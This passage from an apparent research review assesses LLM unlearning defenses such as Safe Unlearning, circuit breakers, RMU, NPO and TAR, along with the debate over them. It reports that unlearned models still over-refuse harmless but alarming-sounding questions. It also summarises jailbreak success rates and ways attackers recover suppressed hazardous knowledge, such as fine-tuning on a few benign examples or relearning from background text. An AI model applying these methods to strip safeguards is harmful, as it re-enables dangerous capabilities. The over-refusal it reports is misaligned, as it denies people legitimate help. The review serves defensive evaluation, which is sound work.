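Removing the refusal part of the DPO loss leaves L₁. Safe Unlearning adds refusal back as a separate term, so the two methods are closely related. With a large β, the DPO loss flattens out once there is a modest gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. With a small β, the gap must grow much larger first, and on Llama the perplexity of harmful answers rose to 855,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore count small-β DPO as an unlearning method. Whether training makes harmful answers less likely, and by how much, seems to matter rather than which tradition the method comes from.

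### The argument over circuit breakers

The strong results for circuit breakers are relevant to a public argument about how much they achieved. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of both the RMU and the circuit-breaker papers, replied to critics online as Dan H. One critic had estimated an 80% chance that someone would find good jailbreaks within three months using only the text of the prompt. Hendrycks answered that even a 20% chance of nobody finding one would be "the most amazing advance in robustness ever". The team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, but experienced jailbreakers it invited to try had "a very hard time". Hendrycks denied ever claiming that the problem was solved.

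The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, since a defense can be breakable and still much harder to break than its predecessors. The 2025 figures fit both positions. GCG succeeded against circuit breakers 3% of the time on Llama and 1% on Mistral, but PAIR succeeded 7% and 19% of the time, respectively. However, neither attack was designed specifically for circuit breakers.

A more serious objection was that circuit breakers might be no better than probing, which trains a small detector to read a model's internal states and flag harmful content. If a detector works as well, a company wouldn't need to modify the model. Hendrycks conceded that the two might perform similarly and said the team hadn't yet tested this. He added that circuit breakers would still be a contribution even then, because nobody had obtained such results with detectors before. That is a reasonable defense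 of the paper, but it doesn't settle whether a company needs to change the model or can just add a detector.

Critics also accused the team of overselling RMU and making it needlessly complicated. Hendrycks, one of RMU's creators, rejected both charges but conceded that RMU now looked more like a circuit breaker that was "just doing a bit of unlearning". He said that RMU destroys some key information, but that this "can be recovered, so it's not comprehensively wiping". This agrees with the results of Łucki and colleagues, who recovered most of the hazardous capabilities from RMU models.

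### The ripple effect

A hundred harmful answers cover only a tiny part of what a model could say, so the low ASR on unseen questions needs explaining. Unlearning some harmful answers also suppresses others that were never in the training data, which Zhang and colleagues call the ripple effect.

Their first evidence is a plot of Llama-3.1's internal states as it processed harmful and harmless answers. They left the question blank so that it couldn't influence the result. The harmful answers formed a cluster separate from the harmless ones, despite covering very different subjects. If the model represents harmful answers in similar ways, training against some of them could plausibly lower the probability of similar ones.

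Harmful answers to different questions also share steps. Advice to use a fake ID appears both in a training answer about buying a gun while underage and in a test answer about smuggling a bomb through an airport. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of that advice in the test answer fell from 0.153 to less than one in a million. Stock openings such as "Here's a plan" became similarly unlikely, but only in response to harmful questions.

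Shared openings can't fully explain the ripple effect, because an attack that forces the opening words on the model still never succeeded on the unseen questions after Safe Unlearning. Shared steps can't fully explain it either, since phrases with no counterpart in the training answers also became improbable. That leaves the clustering of answers to explain much of the effect, but the evidence for the clusters is a two-dimensional plot and a correlation. No experiment changed how tightly the answers cluster to see whether the ripple effect changed too. The results are also compatible with a model that has learned to suppress anything resembling a harmful answer.

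*From Theft to Bomb-Making* suggests a bigger leap than its main experiment tested. Zhang and colleagues split HarmBench's 200 standard questions at random, so the training half contained a broad mix of harms. One training question was about contaminating a city's water with cholera, and one test question was about causing leaks from a high-security biology laboratory. The experiment shows that unlearning generalizes to new questions from the same mix. Testing the title's claim would require training a model on theft alone and then asking it about bombs.

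Their closest test of a real shift in subject used AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 16 risk categories based on regulations and company policies. They attacked the Safe Unlearning version of Llama with GCG on 15 questions from each category. Many of the failures involved implicit harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality, where the task itself is biased and there is no dangerous fact to unlearn. Others depended on policy or context, such as a request for instructions to build a chemical sprayer, which might be used for farming or to poison people.

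PAIR's successes on HarmBench often involved a third kind of case, propaganda with no compact body of facts to unlearn, such as an article minimizing the death toll of the Armenian Genocide. Training on more answers might help with such articles, but it would not help much with the sprayer, because the same answer is acceptable in one context and harmful in another. In cases like the sprayer, a defense has to judge the request, and unlearning was supposed to make that judgment less important.

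### What unlearning costs

Unlearning that spreads to unseen harmful answers could also spread to useful knowledge. To check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers, such as how ATMs work or what legal uses a VPN has. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

This is reassuring about basic facts, but the questions were easy and plainly worded. The same Llama model refused nearly 30% of the harmless questions that sounded alarming. It seems to have kept the related knowledge but become much more likely to refuse when a question merely sounds dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note that adding such questions to the training data can reduce these refusals substantially.

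Finer measurements of lost knowledge are less encouraging. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, also study a "ripple effect", but they use the term for damage to neighboring knowledge. They started from the biology topics in WMDP and ranked Wikipedia articles by their closeness to each one. They then used language models to write five multiple-choice questions per article. The ripple at distance x is

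R(x) = average of [ accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after ] over topics at distance x

For the influenza B virus, the nearest topics are other flu viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing are a few hundred places down the list, and articles beyond about the 500th place are essentially unrelated. Good unlearning would give a large R near the target and almost none far away. All eight methods that Rinberg and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B lost accuracy even on distant topics, though the damage mostly declined gradually with distance. The ranking is imperfect, since a search for Agent Orange also returns a punk band of that name, but occasional mismatches are unlikely to produce the same pattern for every method.

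Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, studied unlearning for chatbot safety, which is closer to the CoAI group's work. They applied seven methods, including NPO, to three models and measured safety, over-refusal and general ability on 18 datasets. Only an explicit refusal counted as a safe response, so gibberish did not count. Safety improved, but over-refusal rose considerably and general ability declined. Part of the damage may come from using TruthfulQA, a fairly narrow set of questions, as the data for preserving normal behavior. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 varied dialogues, and their models' scores on general tests hardly changed.

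However, general tests can miss many gaps in an unlearned model's knowledge. Ko et al. (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions to find such gaps, both close to the unlearned material and further away. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. That figure comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. But the CoAI check didn't search for failures, so its 97% is weak evidence that Safe Unlearning leaves no gaps.

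Preserving harmless knowledge also carries a risk. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can reconstruct a capability, such as a chemical synthesis route, by recombining the benign knowledge it has kept. Wider unlearning would remove more of that knowledge, including biology and chemistry that people have good reasons to ask about.

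## What outside attacks show about unlearning

The CoAI group tested Safe Unlearning only against attackers who control a model's input or the opening words of its answer. Other researchers have tested it on a wider range of prompts and attacked closely related methods by looking inside the model or retraining it.

### Prompts alone

*JPU* includes an outside test of Safe Unlearning. Its largest attack set combines nearly 1,500 published jailbreak prompts with 50 harmful requests, for about 70,000 attacks after filtering. The table gives the ASR in percent.

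| Defense | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15 | 16.43 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45 | 15.65 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15 | 14.80 |
| JPU | 4.44 | 12.20 |

On Llama-3, Safe Unlearning stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is much worse than the group's own results. About a third of the prompts in this set come from GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates existing jailbreak prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning cut GPTFuzzer's success rate from 39% to 1%.

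The two versions of Safe Unlearning may not have been equally strong. The one in *JPU* refused only 5.4% of XSTest's harmless questions on Llama-3, while the group's own Llama-3.1 model refused 29.6%. Gentler training would be expected to reduce both over-refusal and protection. Another third of the prompts come from ReNeLLM, which also worked well on reasoning models. Safe Unlearning did better against GCG in *JPU*, lowering the ASR on Llama-3 from 9.0% to 3.3%. The outside test suggests that the group's figures depend heavily on the training settings and the choice of attacks, but it doesn't refute them.

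JPU leads partly because its training used the same families of attack as the test and drew requests from the same list of 50.

*JPU* also proposes an explanation for why jailbreaks get past unlearning. It compares the parameters that matter most when a model answers a plain harmful request with those that matter most during a successful jailbreak. In the middle layers the two sets barely overlap, so the jailbreak seems to go through parameters that unlearning left alone. Closer to the output, the two sets converge. However, this analysis used Eraser, an earlier method based on gradient ascent, so it is only indirect evidence about Safe Unlearning.

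Changing the format of a test sometimes recovers knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined TAR, which adds protection against retraining to an unlearning step similar to RMU. The first TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

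### Looking inside the model and retraining it

An attacker with access to the weights can do much more. Łucki and colleagues tested three protected versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model that answers 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly without protection. One version used RMU, and another used NPO, the method behind the first term of Safe Unlearning's loss. The third used DPO to teach refusals on hazardous topics. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 25%.

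| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from internal states | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adding computer-optimized text to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Canceling the change that protection makes to internal states | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

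The ten examples came from data that unlearning was supposed to leave intact, so they didn't reteach the model the hazardous facts. They still restored about 92% of the accuracy lost under RMU, 80% under DPO and 66% under NPO. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

RMU shows why one test isn't enough. It was the easiest of the three methods to undo by fine-tuning, even though reading the model's internal states revealed almost nothing, which suggested that the knowledge had been removed.

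The NPO results are the most relevant to Safe Unlearning, and they are somewhat encouraging. NPO resisted every attack in the table better than DPO did, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But their NPO model also lost six points on a test of general knowledge, while RMU lost one. The comparison with DPO also doesn't cleanly separate unlearning from refusal training, because DPO too lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

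Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reached a similar result using loosely related text. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure none of this text directly answered a test question. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on it, they asked them 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

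Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.29 after NPO and 4.97 after relearning. With gradient ascent, its score fell to 1.27 and then rose to 6.2 after relearning, slightly above the original. NPO again resisted relearning better than the cruder gradient ascent, but most of the lost ability came back. On Llama-3-8B, relearning raised the NPO model's score from 1.38 to 3.47, close to the original 3.69.

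A toy experiment in the same paper suggests how harmless text can do this. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearned the lists. When they fine-tuned the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony", it began to produce "Mark" again, although the passages never included that name. The model produced the pair in 100% of tests after 17 steps of relearning if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names improbable without removing the association between them, so restoring one helped restore the other.

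These scores don't directly measure how useful a recovered model would be to someone planning harm. Łucki and colleagues got an RMU model to respond normally again with optimized prompts, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues found RMU easy to reverse on multiple-choice questions but couldn't get the model to complete sentences properly. Still, a model that picks the right option far more often than chance must have kept some of the knowledge.

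### The held-out-facts test

Any relearning attack faces the objection that the model learned the information afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They define full removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead and then unlearned it.

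Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger used five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups.
4. Ask about the fifth group, which the fine-tuning left out.
5. Give the original model the same fine-tuning and compare the two.

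Correct answers on the fifth group, beyond what guessing allows, must come from what unlearning left in the weights. The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group) / (accuracy of the original model on the fifth group)

Both accuracies are measured after the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B, with three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. They tried RMU, training on false answers, and a form of gradient ascent that also preserves other knowledge. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where unlearning left other abilities largely intact.

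The 88% recovery rate isn't an exact measure of how much information survived, because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would still have a recovery rate of about 36%, though that is far below 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the set of historical years, RMU's recovered accuracy stayed high even at settings that badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

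The one exception was a set of randomly generated birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing. Facts added after pretraining may be easier to remove, so NPO's good results on TOFU should be read with caution, because the model also learned about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. Knowledge of how to pick a lock or forge a document mostly comes from pretraining and seems to be harder to remove.

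Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model's knowledge had been removed. If a model hid each fact separately, learning to reveal some might not help it reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide particular birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. But they caution that this artificial case may not represent every way of hiding information. The test also works only for separate facts, so a developer couldn't use it to check whether a model had lost a skill such as coding.

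### What the attacks imply for Safe Unlearning

Direct measurements support the group's claim that Safe Unlearning resists jailbreak prompts. The method held up against many attacks on five models, with known gaps for PAIR and for requests such as propaganda. The *JPU* results add doubt about how well the method works when other researchers use it.

Measurements also support the claim that the resistance extends to unseen questions, at least those from the same mix of harms. But no measurement supports the claim that unlearning directly removes harmful knowledge. ASR and perplexity measure only what the model writes, and the 2025 version of the paper reports no fine-tuning attack. Łucki and colleagues showed that a model that seems to have lost its knowledge can recover most of it after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples. Safe Unlearning may not fail in the same way, since it made harmful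 answers much less likely, and Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning made forgotten names and titles harder to recover. Still, the results for NPO, the most similar method, make full removal unlikely.

If anything, the ripple effect suggests that harmful knowledge is suppressed rather than erased, though no experiment has tested this directly. A harmful answer may need a fact that appears in none of the hundred training answers, and it is not obvious how training on those answers could erase that fact specifically. Training could erase it by accident, but accidental damage should also affect related harmless knowledge, and the group's test of such knowledge found almost no damage. That test was easy, but the damage would still have to be oddly selective to remove knowledge of bomb-making and spare ordinary chemistry.

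Suppressing harmful answers requires much less than removing the knowledge behind them. The group's plots suggest that Llama already represents harmful answers as a recognizable type. If training teaches the model to avoid that type, harmful answers it didn't see in training also become unlikely, without the model losing any facts. This would also help explain the same model's high rate of over-refusal.

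If the model has learned a general aversion to harmful answers, fine-tuning that undoes it for a few subjects should also bring back answers on many others, the reverse of the ripple effect. If the facts are gone, the model should recover only what the fine-tuning taught. HarmBench answers would be a poor choice for this test because they share steps, so retraining on one could teach part of another. A fair test would need to use separate facts from different answers and apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never knew them.

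### How much durability to expect

Even a well-designed relearning test can give a misleading result. Qi and colleagues repeated published tests of TAR and RepNoise, whose developers had reported substantial resistance to fine-tuning. RepNoise tries to scramble a model's internal states on harmful text so that fine-tuning can't restore them.

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR with the developers' code and settings, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of the three failed completely. The best of five runs for each attack scored above 60% on WMDP biology, close to the unprotected model's score. Switching to a standard training program or slightly changing the settings made the attacks more reliable. The original test of RepNoise involved no randomness, and some attacks succeeded once Qi and colleagues shuffled the training data.

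RepNoise and TAR do not seem to have removed what they targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text it was meant to retain restored most of its hazardous knowledge.

TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and highlighted the average result. In the biology tests, 20 of these attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An average is a poor guide to security because an attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works. For the same reason, one failed relearning attack on Safe Unlearning would be weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed, while one clear success would show that knowledge remained.

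Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defenses are worthless. They compare them to safes, which can be rated to survive 15 minutes of expert attack with common tools. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about resistance to fine-tuning, as long as it stated which attacks and how much effort it covered.

Refusal training is easy to undo. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless data cut safety scores by about 50 points on average across 16 models, including three hosted models fine-tuned on a larger dataset. A defense that relearning can undo may therefore still be at least as durable as refusal training. NPO's lead over DPO in tests by Łucki and colleagues is some evidence for this.

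Suppression may be enough for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle, but they worry that developers tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks because nobody can try every prompt. If the developer offers fine-tuning, customers could make the model relearn suppressed knowledge without access to its weights. The developer can inspect the training data, but would catch obviously harmful examples more easily than the general background text that Hu and colleagues used.

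### Keeping the knowledge out

If removing knowledge after training is so difficult, a developer could instead filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to supply the missing information rather than recover it from the model. However, an existing model would have to be retrained from scratch on the filtered data. Deeb and Roger call this impractical given the size of the datasets, and Łucki and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to catch everything harmful. A developer about to train a new model would face only the problem of missed harmful documents.

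Distillation is a possible compromise. The developer applies unlearning to the hazardous material in one model, then trains a fresh model to imitate its outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old weights, so it has no direct way to acquire suppressed knowledge that never appears in those outputs. This still requires another large training run, and the new model may be less capable than the old one. A developer could also design a model so that certain knowledge collects in parts that can later be deleted, but would have to decide before training what might need deleting.

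These approaches suit small, specialized bodies of knowledge, such as the biology behind WMDP. They would be much less effective for the rest of what the CoAI group calls harmful knowledge. A model can write a racist joke or an article denying a genocide without training on hazardous documents, because it can compose both from ordinary language and history.
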